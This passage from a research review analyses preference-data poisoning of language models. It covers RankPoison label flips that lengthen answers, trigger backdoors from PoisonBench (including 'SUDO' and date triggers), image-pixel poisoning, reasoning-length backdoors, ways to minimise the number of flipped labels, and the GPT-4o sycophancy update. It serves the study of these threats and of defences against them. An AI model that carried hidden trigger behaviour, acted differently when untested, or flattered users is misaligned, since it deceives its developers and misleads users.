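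If the harmfulness ratio varies between runs with a standard deviation of $\tau$, the difference between the averages of $m$ clean and $m$ poisoned runs has a standard deviation of at least $\tau\sqrt{2/m}$, however many prompts the tester uses. For 80 percent power, the real difference has to be 2.8 times this standard deviation. If $\tau$ is one percentage point, a tester would need at least three runs of each kind to detect the 2.5-point change, and about 36 of each to detect the 0.66-point change in the 13B model.

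The best reason to trust Wang and colleagues' single runs is that RankPoison produced fewer harmful answers than Random Flip on both sizes of LLaMA and on the second dataset, by 3.8 to 7.4 points. It is therefore fairly safe to conclude that careful selection does less damage than random selection. The claim that it does almost no damage is much weaker.

### PoisonBench's stealthiness score

The stealthiness score of Fu and colleagues concerns the target behaviour without the trigger, not safety. For attacks that make a model mention a chosen name, they define attack success (AS) and the stealthiness score (SS) as

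$$\mathrm{AS} = f^{\text{trigger}} - f^{\text{clean}}, \qquad \mathrm{SS} = 1 - \big|f^{\text{no-trigger}} - f^{\text{clean}}\big|$$

where $f^{\text{trigger}}$ and $f^{\text{no-trigger}}$ are the shares of the poisoned model's answers that mention the name with and without the trigger, and $f^{\text{clean}}$ is the share for a clean model. If a clean model mentions Tesla in 1 percent of its answers, and the poisoned model does so in 60 percent with the trigger and 2 percent without it, attack success is 59 percentage points and the stealthiness score is 99 percent.

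For attacks that make answers worse in some respect, such as honesty, they replace the frequency with $r$, the average rating that a reward model called ArmoRM gives for that quality:

$$\mathrm{AS} = r^{\text{clean}} - r^{\text{trigger}}, \qquad \mathrm{SS} = 1 - \big|r^{\text{no-trigger}} - r^{\text{clean}}\big|$$

The subtraction in the formula for attack success now runs the other way because the attacker wants the rating to fall.

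Neither score measures harmlessness unless that is the quality under attack. Fu and colleagues recognise this and examine side effects separately, under the name "locality". One model they poisoned to mention Trump had a stealthiness score above 99, but the share of comparisons it won on harmlessness fell from 63 to 30 percent. An attack that fails completely can also score 100 percent, because a model that learned nothing from the poison mentions the name as rarely as a clean model does.

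For an attack without a trigger, such as RankPoison's main one, $f^{\text{trigger}}$ and $f^{\text{no-trigger}}$ are the same quantity, so $\mathrm{SS} = 1 - |\mathrm{AS}|$. The better such an attack works, the less stealthy it is by this measure. Stealth percentages from different poisoning papers may therefore not be comparable, because the papers may define stealth differently.

### Prompts and settings that the tests leave out

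Wang and colleagues' published examples are blunt requests, such as how to make a bomb at home. People who want harmful text often disguise the request as fiction or argue with the model, and a model that refuses the blunt version may comply with the disguised one. Researchers could test for this with SORRY-Bench, for instance, which includes versions of its prompts in other writing styles and with persuasion techniques. Wang and colleagues report no test of this kind, so their results don't show whether the poisoned model's refusals are as firm as the clean model's.

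They also don't report a test for needless refusals. A model that refused every request would have a harmfulness ratio of zero, so a low ratio is reassuring only if the model still answers harmless questions. XSTest checks this with safe prompts that resemble dangerous ones. *Safety for Whom?* found that further training could reduce needless refusals while making a model comply with more harmful requests. An attack might instead keep the harmfulness ratio steady by making the model refuse questions it used to answer. The GPT-4 comparison for helpfulness would probably reveal a large increase in needless refusals, but not a small one.

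For newer models that can reason before answering, test results can also depend on whether reasoning is switched on. Kaplan fine-tuned one such open model, Qwen3.5-9B, on medical advice of which three quarters was subtly harmful, then asked it questions about whether it would seek more resources or access than its task required. With reasoning on, it gave the aligned answer about as often as a model fine-tuned on correct advice, but with reasoning off, it did so 30 percentage points less often. Kaplan trained the model on example answers rather than preference labels, so poisoned preferences may have different effects. Still, a developer who tested only the default setting, with reasoning on, would have missed the change, and operators do turn reasoning off to save money.

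### The sycophancy update of April 2025

An accident at OpenAI shows that a change in a model's everyday behaviour can get through a real release process. On April 25, 2025, the company finished rolling out an update to GPT-4o, then a ChatGPT model. The updated model flattered users, confirmed their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes this as the company's own mistake and does not suggest an attack.

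Preference data seem to have contributed. The update added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which can favour agreeable answers. According to OpenAI's early assessment, this and other changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. Each change had looked beneficial when tested alone.

Before release, OpenAI's automated evaluations generally looked good, and the small group of users who tried the model seemed to like it. The safety evaluations that could block a release focused on direct harm by malicious users, and no release evaluation measured sycophancy. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI gave more weight to the favourable numbers and released it. By April 27, the sycophancy was clear. The company changed the model's system prompt that night and began restoring the previous version the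 next day.

As with RankPoison, training on preferences changed a behaviour that the blocking safety tests did not cover. User ratings might have served as a warning, but they favoured the sycophantic model, much as a judge that likes long answers would favour a model poisoned to give them. Sycophancy was conspicuous, though. OpenAI, which had 500 million weekly users according to *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, its first statement on the incident, recognised the problem within two days of early use. Answers that are a third longer might not cause alarm so quickly.

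OpenAI has since said that it will treat problems of personality and behaviour as reasons to block a release, add tests for sycophancy and give more weight to testers' impressions. It also concedes that evaluations will not catch everything and that subtle changes in tone or style may be noticed only once people use the model. Developers could at least add a simple test for length inflation by recording the average length of answers to a fixed set of prompts at every release and requiring an explanation when it jumps.

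## Other behaviours and hidden triggers

A developer who tracked answer length at every release would probably notice RankPoison's main attack, so an attacker might prefer a habit that nobody tracks. Wang and colleagues tried one such habit, an exclamatory tone, by flipping 5 percent of the labels in favour of answers with more exclamation marks. The trained model's exclamation mark frequency was 76.31 percent, compared with 1.70 percent for the clean model. These figures are presumably the share of answers that contain at least one exclamation mark.

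This effect isn't comparable with the 36 percent growth in length, though it looks much stronger, because an answer counts if it contains even one exclamation mark. A rare feature may also be easier to teach. In a linear reward model, the clean labels counteract a change in a feature's weight only on pairs whose answers differ in that feature. Nearly all pairs differ in length, but if only one in ten differs in exclamation marks, the counteracting effect is about a tenth as strong, and the same push from the poisoned data moves the weight about ten times as far.

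Wang and colleagues give no harmfulness ratio for this variant, so it shows that flipped labels can teach a second behaviour, but not that safety training holds when they do. It might not, because answers that comply with a request may well open with "Sure!", while refusals tend to be flat in tone. Flipping labels to favour exclamatory answers could therefore also reward compliance, unless the quality filter happened to remove those pairs.

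### A trigger already in the prompts

An attacker can also try to hide a behaviour by confining it to certain prompts. Wang and colleagues tried to make a model give longer answers when a prompt contained the trigger word "How", by flipping preference labels only on prompts with that word.

| Measure | Clean | Random Flip | RankPoison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean length with "How" (tokens) | 65.27 | 67.08 | 80.82 |
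| Mean length without "How" (tokens) | 62.26 | 61.29 | 71.09 |
| Longer than the clean answer, with "How" | – | 45.90% | 70.15% |
| Longer than the clean answer, without "How" | – | 37.62% | 54.37% |
| Harmfulness ratio with "How" | 1.87% | 9.70% | 2.61% |
| Harmfulness ratio without "How" | 8.49% | 19.60% | 14.26% |

Answers grew by 15.6 tokens on prompts with the trigger and by 8.8 on prompts without it, so the unwanted increase was more than half as large as the intended one. The 54.37 percent is also stronger evidence of this unwanted effect than it first appears. After Random Flip, answers without the trigger were about as long as the clean model's, yet only 37.62 percent of them were longer. Many answers must have tied in length, so an unaffected model would write the longer answer on well under half of the prompts.

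Wang and colleagues flipped no labels for prompts without "How", yet the harmfulness ratio on those prompts rose by two thirds. This weakens the claim that the attack preserves safety. A general safety test would contain plenty of these prompts, and a tester would need about 470 of them for each model to have a four-in-five chance of detecting the rise, compared with 2,000 for the main attack.

The backdoored model was also more harmful overall, giving harmful answers to an estimated 11 or 12 percent of all test prompts, compared with 9.90 percent after the main attack. The estimate assumes that between a sixth and just over a quarter of the prompts contained "How", a range inferred from the clean model's averages. The trigger was meant to make the attack less conspicuous, but it made the attack more conspicuous in a safety test.

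A weaker filter may be part of the reason. Fewer than a quarter of the prompts contained "How", so Wang and colleagues had to take all their flips, still 5 percent of the dataset, from a much smaller pool. The clean reward model scored the shorter answer higher in 67 percent of test pairs with "How". If the annotators preferred the shorter answer equally often, at most 17 percent of the dataset were candidates for flipping. The filter kept 10 percent of the dataset, or at least 60 percent of the candidates, compared with about 43 percent in the main attack by the same reasoning. The backdoor version would then have flipped more pairs whose answers differed widely in safety. This doesn't explain why the damage appeared mainly on prompts without the trigger, and Wang and colleagues offer no explanation.

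### Making a model mention a name

The broadest test of other behaviours is PoisonBench, which Fu and colleagues presented at the machine learning conference ICML in 2025. They poisoned 22 models of 0.5 to 32 billion parameters. For each of four subjects (Tesla, Starbucks, Trump and immigration), they took 3 percent of the pairs in hh-rlhf and had GPT-4o-mini work the subject into the preferred answer. They added the trigger "What do you think?" to the end of the prompt and trained with DPO. This attack is data injection, so an annotator who can only choose between two answers could not carry it out.

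The attack's effect varied widely between models. With the trigger present, the share of answers mentioning the name rose by an average of 0.67 percentage points in Yi-1.5-9b and 81.9 in Qwen-1.5-14b. The effect also varied between names within the same model. In Llama-2-7b, the attack added 96 points for Trump and 4 for Tesla. Fu and colleagues suggest that the effect may depend on how often a clean model already mentions the name.

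Larger models were not consistently safer. In the Qwen-2.5 family, the attack's average success was 8 points at 0.5 billion parameters, 31 at 7 billion, 78 at 14 billion and 54 at 32 billion. In Llama-2, it fell from 67 points at 7 billion to 12 at 13 billion. Fu and colleagues tested six sizes of Qwen-2.5 and only two of Llama-2, too few to establish a general trend. Still, developers shouldn't count on scale for protection.

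The wording of the trigger mattered as much as the choice of model. Llama-3-8b looked resistant to the Tesla attack, at 6 points, until Fu and colleagues replaced "What do you think?" with "SUDO", which raised success to 97. "Energy saving mode" reached 94, while "please" managed only 7. They observe that triggers tend to work better when they don't fit the surrounding text. Wang and colleagues' trigger, "How", is an ordinary word, which spares the attacker from editing the prompt but may be harder for a model to distinguish from everything else people write. A low score in the main comparison may mean only that the trigger was poor.

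Without the trigger, most of the poisoned models behaved normally. In 19 of the 22, the frequency of the names changed by less than 2 points on average. Llama-2-13b was the clearest exception, with an average change of 7 points and a change of 16 points for Starbucks.

Fu and colleagues checked safety for only three models. They gave each model prompts containing the trigger and had GPT-4o-mini compare the model's answers with the originally preferred answers in hh-rlhf. The table shows the percentage of comparisons each model won on harmlessness, with the attack's success in brackets.

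| Model | Clean | Tesla | Starbucks | Trump | Immigration |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-2 | 64 | 67 (1) | 67 (3) | 66 (1) | 60 (9) |
| Llama-3-8b | 56 | 45 (6) | 54 (14) | 54 (86) | 41 (64) |
| Qwen-1.5-14b | 63 | 58 (65) | 50 (98) | 30 (83) | 41 (82) |

Phi-2 stayed about as harmless as before, but the attack on it had mostly failed. Qwen-1.5-14b, the most vulnerable of the 22 models, became less harmless with every name. Fu and colleagues conclude that more successful attacks seem to have larger side effects. The Llama-3-8b results fit this less well. The Trump attack succeeded there and lowered harmlessness by only 2 points, whereas the Tesla attack failed and lowered it by 11.

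The Trump attack on Llama-3-8b is the best evidence in PoisonBench that a strong new behaviour can leave harmlessness nearly intact, but the model's win rate on helpfulness fell from 71 to 54 percent. These comparisons are a poor substitute for a test of refusals, because a judge may mark an answer down for needlessly mentioning a politician or immigration even if the model would still refuse to help with a crime. On balance, the results suggest that an attacker who ignores safety when choosing pairs will often damage it, which is roughly what Random Flip showed for length.

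### Safety that holds only until the trigger appears

An unsafe model can pass its safety tests if its harmful behaviour appears only with a trigger the testers don't know. Fu and colleagues also built attacks that lower the quality of answers by swapping labels and adding the trigger to the prompt. On Llama-2-7b, an attack aimed at harmlessness cut the average harmlessness rating by 23 points when the trigger was present and changed it by less than one point when it was absent. RankPoison's two aims are different, since its attacker wants the model to stay harmless on every prompt, but the two attacks could look alike to an outside tester.

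The same method worked unevenly on other qualities. Swapping 5 percent of the pairs in UltraFeedback, a dataset that rates answers on several qualities separately, lowered helpfulness by 21 to 58 points, depending on the model, but never lowered honesty by more than 12. Fu and colleagues preferred to swap pairs whose answers were close in overall quality, because those swaps are harder to spot in the data. RankPoison's filter also selects near-ties, but to protect the trained model's safety.

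A trigger can be the date rather than a phrase that someone types. In another experiment, Fu and colleagues added a line giving the current year to every prompt. Clean pairs were dated 2022 or 2023, and poisoned pairs, which made up 3 percent of the data, were dated 2024 or 2025. Llama-3-8b's helpfulness rating was 63 for prompts dated 2020 to 2023 and 27 for those dated 2024 and 2025. It stayed low for 2026 and 2027, at 28 and 32, although the model had never seen those years in training. A model like this could pass every test in the year of its release and change its behaviour later, without the attacker doing anything more.

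However, the attacker in this experiment controlled the date line on both the clean and the poisoned pairs. An attacker with access to only 3 percent of the data would need a dataset that already included dates and a product that puts the date in its prompts.

### Learning the preference without the habit

A poisoned reward model can only reward text that the policy sometimes writes. This seriously limits an attacker who wants the model to produce an unusual name or opinion, but it doesn't hinder length inflation, because some of a model's answers are always longer than others.

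In 2024, before PoisonBench, Baumgärtner and colleagues poisoned two stages of training. In their experiments on hh-rlhf, they added 2,000 poisoned pairs, which made up 4.6 percent of the preference data, and poisoned 2.3 percent of the supervised fine-tuning data. Some of the added pairs contrasted a favourable mention of a target name with an unfavourable one, so that the reward model would learn the sentiment as well as the name.

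The supervised examples can matter a great deal because the policy trains only on the best-scoring of its 32 answers to each prompt. If the policy mentions Coca Cola in one answer in 1,000, the chance that at least one of the 32 answers mentions it is about 3 percent. If supervised fine-tuning first raises the rate to 2 percent, the reward model can favour an answer that mentions Coca Cola on 48 percent of prompts. Baumgärtner and colleagues' results therefore reflect the supervised examples as well as the preference poisoning. An attacker who could reach only the preference labels would probably have done worse.

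DPO has no sampling step, but it can also leave a gap between the text a model prefers and the text it writes. In *Adversarial Benchmarks and BenchDoor Attacks*, Wu, Hong and colleagues (2026) studied poisoned training data that also raises a model's benchmark score, which gives developers a reason to use the data. Most of their experiments used supervised fine-tuning, and the attacks succeeded on 82 to 100 percent of test prompts with 2 to 10 percent of the data poisoned.

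In an appendix, they tried preference data instead, with one pair in ten poisoned. Each poisoned pair had a prompt about artificial intelligence, a preferred answer that included an unrequested negative opinion of it, and a rejected answer that gave similar information without the opinion. The topic itself was the trigger. After DPO, the share of new prompts about AI that got negative answers rose from 1 percent to 30 percent for Pythia-2.8B and from 1 percent to 7 percent for Qwen2.5-7B.

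The models had nevertheless learned the preference in the poisoned labels. After training, Pythia gave the attacker's answer a higher probability than the rejected answer on 98.7 percent of the poisoned training pairs, up from 6.5 percent. For Qwen, the share rose from 1.3 to 99.6 percent. Wu, Hong and colleagues suggest that DPO's loss is the cause, because it depends only on how the two probabilities change relative to each other. If training halves the probability of the attacker's answer and makes the rejected answer a hundred times less likely, the gap between their log-probabilities widens by $\log 50 \approx 3.9$. The loss therefore falls, even though the model has become less likely to write the attacker's answer.

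This is a useful warning against measuring an attack by the preferences a model has learned, but it doesn't show that DPO resists poisoning in general. Fu and colleagues also used DPO and got success rates above 80 points by poisoning 3 percent of the data. Their trigger was a fixed phrase and their target a single name, which are probably easier to learn than a topic and an attitude. Wu, Hong and colleagues ran each experiment only once.

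Their runs provide little evidence that safety was preserved, because they report no measure of refusals or harmful answers for the preference attack. They report that the models became more helpful, with Qwen's score rising from 58.2 to 76.5 percent, but they compare it with the model before any preference training. A clean round of DPO might have raised the score as much or more.

### Correct labels on altered images

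The attacks described so far all leave a label or a piece of text that a careful reader might question. Jian and Yang's attack on models that answer questions about pictures avoids this by changing only pixels. One of their poisoned pairs contains a photograph of Joe Biden and a question about who the person is, with "Joe Biden" marked as a better answer than "Donald Trump". An honest annotator would choose the same label, yet after training on such pairs the model identifies Trump as Biden.

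The method works through gradients. Let $T$ be the margin by which the model prefers the correct answer on photographs of Trump, and let $g_t$ be the gradient of that margin. Let $g_p$ be the gradient of the DPO loss on the poisoned pairs. One training step with learning rate $\eta$ moves the model's parameters by $-\eta g_p$, so the poisoned pairs change the margin by approximately

$$\Delta T \approx -\eta\,\langle g_t, g_p\rangle$$

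where the angle brackets denote the inner product, which is large when the two gradients point the same way. The attacker therefore adjusts the pixels of the Biden photographs to bring $g_p$ into line with $g_t$, changing no colour value by more than 8 steps out of 255. Jian and Yang then rank the pairs by how much each should reduce the margin, and keep the best. Images made with one model also affected others, though less strongly.

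They compared this with an ordinary label attack, which used the target photographs themselves and marked the wrong answer as preferred. The figures are the share of test images on which Qwen3-VL-2B, a two-billion-parameter model, made the mistake the attacker intended.

| Mistake | Poisoning ratio | Random pixel noise | Wrong labels | Crafted pixels, correct labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calling Trump Biden | 2% | 2.5% | 83.8% | 79.8% |
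| Calling a red car blue | 5% | 0.0% | 64.0% | 66.5% |
| Calling a red traffic light green | 2% | 1.0% | 98.5% | 98.0% |

Wrong labels worked slightly better than correct ones on two of the three tasks, so an attacker loses almost no effectiveness by using correct labels. Having people recheck the labels may therefore not protect preference data about images.

Jian and Yang also made a model misjudge how healthy junk food is, succeeding 97 percent of the time after poisoning 2 percent of the data. An ordinary test of refusals would probably not catch any of these mistakes. Jian and Yang checked that the poisoned models still answered correctly about unaffected images and scored about as well as before on two general tests, but they did not measure refusals or harmful answers.

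One of their side results is nevertheless relevant to safety. Models in the InternVL3.5 family tend to refuse to identify people in photographs. Before preference training, the smallest model correctly named Biden in 15 percent of the test images of him. After DPO on the same selected pairs with unaltered photographs, it named him in 46.5 percent, and with the altered ones in 48.5 percent. The training seems to have weakened the refusals, and the hidden pixel changes contributed little. Pairs that reward naming a person can teach a model to name people, even if every label is correct and every image is genuine.

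### Longer reasoning

Length attacks could also target reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before answering. These steps take computation, and a service may charge for them even if it doesn't display them. A developer who logged only the length of final answers would miss an increase in the length of the intermediate steps.

*BadThink* (2025) describes a backdoor of this kind that makes the model reason at much greater length when the trigger appears, while still reaching the correct answer. The attacker's second aim is to preserve accuracy instead of harmlessness, so a test that marks only final answers would not detect the attack. The poisoned data consists of long reasoning traces, written with a language model's help so that they read naturally.

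*BadReasoner* (2025) lets an attacker adjust how much extra reasoning the model does by repeating the trigger. Its poisoned examples pair a prompt containing the trigger once with a reasoning trace that has one extra step, and a prompt containing it twice with a trace that has two extra steps. Clean examples in the same dataset teach the model to reason normally when the trigger is absent.

BadReasoner poisons supervised data, which the model learns to imitate, so its results don't show whether flipped preference labels could have the same effect. BadThink also works through the content of the reasoning traces. In both attacks, the attacker supplies the long reasoning directly, which is easier than RankPoison's task of finding existing pairs where the longer text lost.

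Chaudhari, Rathbun and colleagues (2026), in *Thought-Transfer*, also poisoned supervised traces, but with a different goal. They inserted a bias, such as a product recommendation, into the reasoning without changing the questions or the correct final answers, so checking those answers would not have exposed the altered examples. The bias then appeared in answers on subjects that the training data did not cover, with success rates above 70 percent, while scores on reasoning benchmarks improved by 10 to 15 percent.

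The closest preference-based attack, BoT, has the opposite effect. According to Chaudhari and colleagues, it uses either fine-tuning or DPO to make a model skip its reasoning when a trigger appears. That would save tokens, but it could also remove any protection the reasoning gives.

Work meant to improve models provides good evidence that preference pairs can lengthen reasoning. *Thinking Preference Optimization* (2025) proposes DPO on pairs in which a long reasoning trace is preferred to a short one, deliberately encouraging longer outputs to improve a model already trained on long examples with few extra resources. An attacker could try to create the same signal by flipping pairs in which the shorter trace was preferred. The attacker could flip only pairs where both traces reach the correct answer, as RankPoison flips only pairs close in safety. It is an open question whether this would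 waste computation or make the model reason better, and if accuracy improved, the developer might welcome the change.

### The preference attacks compared

The table covers the attacks that alter preference data. Success means something different in almost every row, so the figures can't rank the attacks.

| Behaviour | What the attacker alters | Poisoning ratio | Success | Evidence on safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
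| Exclamation marks (Wang and colleagues) | Labels | 5% | Frequency of 76.31%, against 1.70% in the clean model | No figure given |
| Longer answers to "How" questions (Wang and colleagues) | Labels | 5% | Longer on 70.15% of prompts with the trigger, 54.37% without | Harmful answers up from 1.87% to 2.61% with the trigger, and from 8.49% to 14.26% without |
| Mentioning a name (Fu and colleagues) | Preferred answers and prompts | 3% | Average rise of 0.67 to 81.9 points | Harmlessness compared for three models, with falls of up to 33 points |
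| Praising or criticising a name (Baumgärtner and colleagues) | New pairs, plus supervised data | 4.6% of pairs on hh-rlhf | Frequency at least doubled in most experiments, across both datasets | Reward model still accurate on ordinary pairs, which is not a test of refusals |
| Negative remarks about AI (Wu and colleagues, BenchDoor) | Preference pairs | 10% | 30% on Pythia-2.8B, 7% on Qwen2.5-7B | Helpfulness only |
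| Mistakes about images (Jian and Yang) | Pixels, with correct labels | 2% or 5% | 66.5% to 98.0% on Qwen3-VL-2B | Accuracy and general ability only |

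## How many labels must be changed

Nearly all the results for RankPoison come from flipping 5 percent of the labels. An attacker who could succeed by flipping a tenth as many would need far less access to the data, so the danger depends a good deal on how quickly the effect weakens as fewer labels are flipped.

### Measured effects at different ratios

Wang and colleagues repeated their main experiment with 1, 3, 5, 10 and 20 percent of the labels flipped, with the quality filter keeping the same 25 percent of the dataset each time. At 1 percent, both RankPoison and Random Flip failed by their criterion, because the poisoned model wrote a longer answer than the clean one on fewer than half of the test prompts, with ties counted against the attack. RankPoison first succeeded at 3 percent. They tested no ratio between 1 and 3 percent, so its threshold in their setting is somewhere between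 about 3,300 and 9,900 labels. At every ratio from 3 percent up, RankPoison lengthened more answers than Random Flip and produced fewer harmful ones.

When more than 5 percent of the labels were flipped, RankPoison lengthened noticeably fewer answers. Wang and colleagues attribute this to the filter. To flip 20 percent of the labels, the attacker has to flip four in five of the pairs that the filter keeps, compared with one in five at 5 percent, and many of those pairs have answers that differ little in length.

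This explains why extra flips would add little, but not why they would weaken the attack. With the same filter and ranking, the 10 percent attack flips every pair that the 5 percent attack does, plus more pairs in which the longer answer had lost. In a simple linear reward model, the additional flips would raise the weight on length further. The decline probably has another cause, such as how PPO responded to the reward model or ordinary variation between training runs. An attacker with a larger budget could also loosen the filter, accepting more harm for more length. Wang and colleagues did not test this, so the decline may be specific to their setup.

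Fu and colleagues studied much lower ratios, from 0.01 to 5 percent, with the PoisonBench attack that makes a model mention a name when a trigger is present. They fitted the relation

$$\log f = k\,r + c$$

where $f$ is the share of answers that mention the name, $r$ is the poisoning ratio written as a fraction, and $k$ and $c$ are constants for each model and name. The table compares what the fitted equations predict at a ratio of 3 percent with what the main PoisonBench experiment found at that ratio. $R^2$ is the share of the variation in $\log f$ that the equation accounts for.

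| Model and name | $k$ | $c$ | $R^2$ | Predicted frequency at 3% | Measured rise at 3% (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-2, Tesla | 93.94 | −7.22 | 0.99 | 1.2% | 1.3 |
| Phi-2, Trump | 58.04 | −5.68 | 0.89 | 1.9% | 1.3 |
| Llama-3-8b, Tesla | 143.37 | −7.41 | 0.97 | 4.5% | 5.6 |
| Llama-3-8b, Trump | 182.83 | −4.85 | 0.71 | 189% | 86.1 |
| Qwen-1.5-14b, Tesla | 153.99 | −7.36 | 0.97 | 6.5% | 64.8 |
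| Qwen-1.5-14b, Trump | 182.42 | −5.82 | 0.98 | 71% | 82.9 |

The equation describes exponential growth, with each additional percentage point of poisoned data multiplying the frequency of the name by 1.8 in the slowest of the six cases and 6.2 in the fastest. At a ratio of 0.1 percent, even the fastest case raises the frequency by only a fifth, from 0.78 to 0.94 percent of answers. The equation therefore doesn't support Fu and colleagues' conclusion that even a minimal amount of poisoned data can change a model substantially.

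The equation also fails at higher ratios, because a frequency cannot exceed 100 percent and three of the six lines pass that limit before the ratio reaches 5 percent. For Tesla on Qwen-1.5-14b, it predicts a tenth of what the main experiment found. It roughly describes how the effect begins to grow, and it applies to rewritten answers with a trigger. Nobody has fitted a similar curve for label flips that lengthen answers. There is little reason to expect the same shape, because mentions of Tesla start near zero and can increase a hundredfold, whereas answers that already average 63 tokens have no room to grow that much.

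### The fewest flips for a given result

RankPoison flips the pairs at the top of its two rankings, and some of those flips may be unnecessary. Kusaka and colleagues worked out how to find the smallest number of flips that would produce the same reward model.

The result is exact when the reward model is linear and its features are fixed. Flipping a label then shifts the gradient by the pair's feature difference, so only the total shift affects training. Two sets of flips with the same total shift produce the same reward model, and the attacker can use the smaller set.

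Suppose the only feature is length, and the answers in three pairs differ by 1, 1 and 2 units. An attacker can shift the gradient by 2 by flipping the labels of both pairs that differ by 1, or by flipping only the label of the pair that differs by 2.

With a second feature, the attacker may need two flips again. Suppose the pair with the difference of 2 also differs by 1 in harmlessness, and the other two pairs do not differ in harmlessness. Flipping that pair now also changes the weight on harmlessness, so the attacker has to flip another pair to cancel the change. The attacker has to match one total for each feature, and has more ways to do so when there are more pairs.

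To state the general problem, let $N$ be the number of pairs and $n$ the number of features. The matrix $\Phi$ has a column for each pair, containing its feature differences. The vector $\theta_O$ holds the original labels, with an entry of 1 if the annotator preferred the first answer and 0 if they preferred the second, and $\theta_A$ holds the labels after an existing attack such as RankPoison. The attacker looks for a vector of label changes $\zeta$ that solves

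$$\min_{\zeta}\ \lVert\zeta\rVert_1 \quad\text{subject to}\quad \Phi\zeta = \Phi(\theta_A-\theta_O), \qquad 0 \le \theta_O+\zeta \le 1$$

Here $\lVert\zeta\rVert_1$ is the sum of the absolute changes, which equals the number of flips if every change is a full flip. The equation requires the same total shift as the original attack, and the inequality keeps every label between 0 and 1. Entries of $\zeta$ may be fractions, as when several annotators label the same pair and only some are dishonest. Allowing fractions makes the problem convex, so standard software can find the best solution efficiently. With one label per pair, the attacker must round the fractions to whole flips, which makes the result approximate.

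Kusaka and colleagues also derive limits on the minimum cost, $C_{\min}$. Let $v = \theta_A-\theta_O$ be the original attack's label changes, and let $Pv$ be what remains of them after removing everything that has no effect on the reward model. (Formally, $P=\Phi^{\dagger}\Phi$, where $\Phi^{\dagger}$ is the pseudo-inverse of $\Phi$.) Then

$$\frac{\lVert Pv\rVert_2^2}{\lVert Pv\rVert_\infty} \;\le\; C_{\min} \;\le\; \min\left\{\left\lVert\frac{\alpha^{*}v+\bar\alpha\,Pv}{\alpha^{*}+\bar\alpha}\right\rVert_1,\ \lVert v\rVert_1\right\}$$

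The lower limit is the sum of the squared entries of $Pv$ divided by the largest absolute entry of $Pv$. The upper limit comes from mixing two attacks that are known to work, the original and one that changes the labels by $Pv$. The second attack can push some labels below 0 or above 1, and $\alpha^{*}$ is the furthest any label falls outside that range. The mixture brings the labels back into range by using the slack in the original attack, $\bar\alpha$, the smallest distance of any entry of $\theta_A$ from 0 or 1. If $\alpha^{*}$ is zero, no mixing is necessary and the upper limit is the smaller of $\lVert Pv\rVert_1$ and the original attack's total label change.

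In the example with one feature, if all three original labels are 1, then $v=(-1,-1,0)$ and $Pv=(-\tfrac13,-\tfrac13,-\tfrac23)$. The lower limit is 1 and the upper limit is $\tfrac43$, compared with the original 2 label changes. The single flip achieves the true minimum of 1.

For most real datasets, the upper limit does not guarantee that an attacker can change fewer labels than in the original attack. If each pair has one label, every entry of $\theta_A$ is 0 or 1, so there is no slack, and the limit equals the number of labels changed in the original attack unless $Pv$ keeps every label in range. The lower limit is more useful, because a developer could use it to calculate which reward models an untrusted annotator with a given number of labels could not produce, at least if the features stayed fixed.

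The number of features matters because $Pv$ can vary in at most $n$ independent directions, while $v$ can vary in $N$. If there are fewer pairs than features, and no pair's feature differences are a linear combination of the others', $Pv$ equals $v$. No other set of flips then has the same effect, so the attacker can't use fewer. When pairs far outnumber features, multiplying by $P$ can remove most of $v$. In simulations with random features, Kusaka and colleagues found that fewer flips could achieve the same effect once there were about five times as many pairs as features. The reduction grew more slowly with dataset size for RankPoison than for random flips, probably because random flips partly cancel one another, whereas RankPoison's flips already push in the same direction.

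For the same target, adding features can raise the minimum number of labels an attacker must change but never lower it. This suggests that larger models, which tend to have more features, are safer. However, developers usually train the whole network, which changes the features as well as their weights. In the worst case, all the features would collapse into a single one that matched the attacker's target, and the attacker would have only one total to match. Kusaka and colleagues consider that case too pessimistic because real training would not reliably produce it.

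### RankPoison on models trained with DPO

Kusaka and colleagues then tested the method on language models trained with DPO, without holding the features fixed. They flipped 5 percent of the labels with RankPoison, using Wang and colleagues' settings, and trained each model for three passes over the data. They also used the untrained model's features to calculate a smaller set of flips, and trained another copy on those labels.

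Length inflation here is the average per-prompt percentage change in answer length from the clean model to the poisoned model. The last column of the table gives the reduction in the number of label flips.

| Dataset and model | Pairs per feature | Longer with RankPoison | Longer with fewer flips | Flips saved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PKU-SafeRLHF, Phi-3.5-mini | 24 | 44% ± 1 | 40% ± 1 | 13.4% |
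| PKU-SafeRLHF, Llama-2-7b | 18 | 29% ± 2 | 29% ± 1 | 10.6% |
| PKU-SafeRLHF, Llama-2-13b | 14 | 25% ± 1 | 37% ± 1 | 8.2% |
| hh-rlhf, Phi-3.5-mini | 52 | 55% ± 2 | 27% ± 2 | 30.4% |
| hh-rlhf, Llama-2-7b | 39 | 108% ± 36 | 87% ± 5 | 29.8% |
| hh-rlhf, Llama-2-13b | 31 | 163% ± 55 | 127% ± 15 | 20.0% |

RankPoison lengthened answers in all six cases. This is good evidence that the attack doesn't depend on PPO or on the older LLaMA and OPT models used in the original experiments. The effect shrank as models got larger on PKU-SafeRLHF but grew on hh-rlhf, so the results show no general trend with scale.

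The figures above 100 percent need some caution because averaging percentages gives great weight to prompts that the clean model answered in a few words. A 5-token answer that grows to 50 tokens counts as a 900 percent increase, as much as nine 100-token answers that each double. Such short answers occur on hh-rlhf, where the clean model's answer was sometimes empty and Kusaka and colleagues had to leave those prompts out. The large standard errors for the two Llama models are consistent with a few prompts having a strong influence. These percentages are also not comparable with Wang and colleagues' 36 percent, which is the change in average length rather than an average of percentage changes.

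As the theory predicts, the savings rise with the number of pairs per feature in every case, from 8.2 percent at 14 pairs per feature to 30.4 percent at 52. On a third dataset, which had slightly fewer training pairs than the smallest model had features, the method saved nothing. But even the largest saving lowers the poisoning ratio from 5 percent to about 3.5 percent, and an attacker who couldn't change 5 percent of the labels usually couldn't change 3.5 percent either.

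The attacks that flipped fewer labels also did not reliably have the same effect. With Phi-3.5-mini on hh-rlhf, the attack used 30 percent fewer flips but produced only half the length inflation. Ordinary RankPoison with 30 percent fewer flips might have done as well or better, but Kusaka and colleagues don't report that comparison. With Llama-2-13b on PKU-SafeRLHF, fewer flips made answers longer, which the theory doesn't predict. Differences of this size suggest that rounding, changing features or chance matters as much as the calculation.

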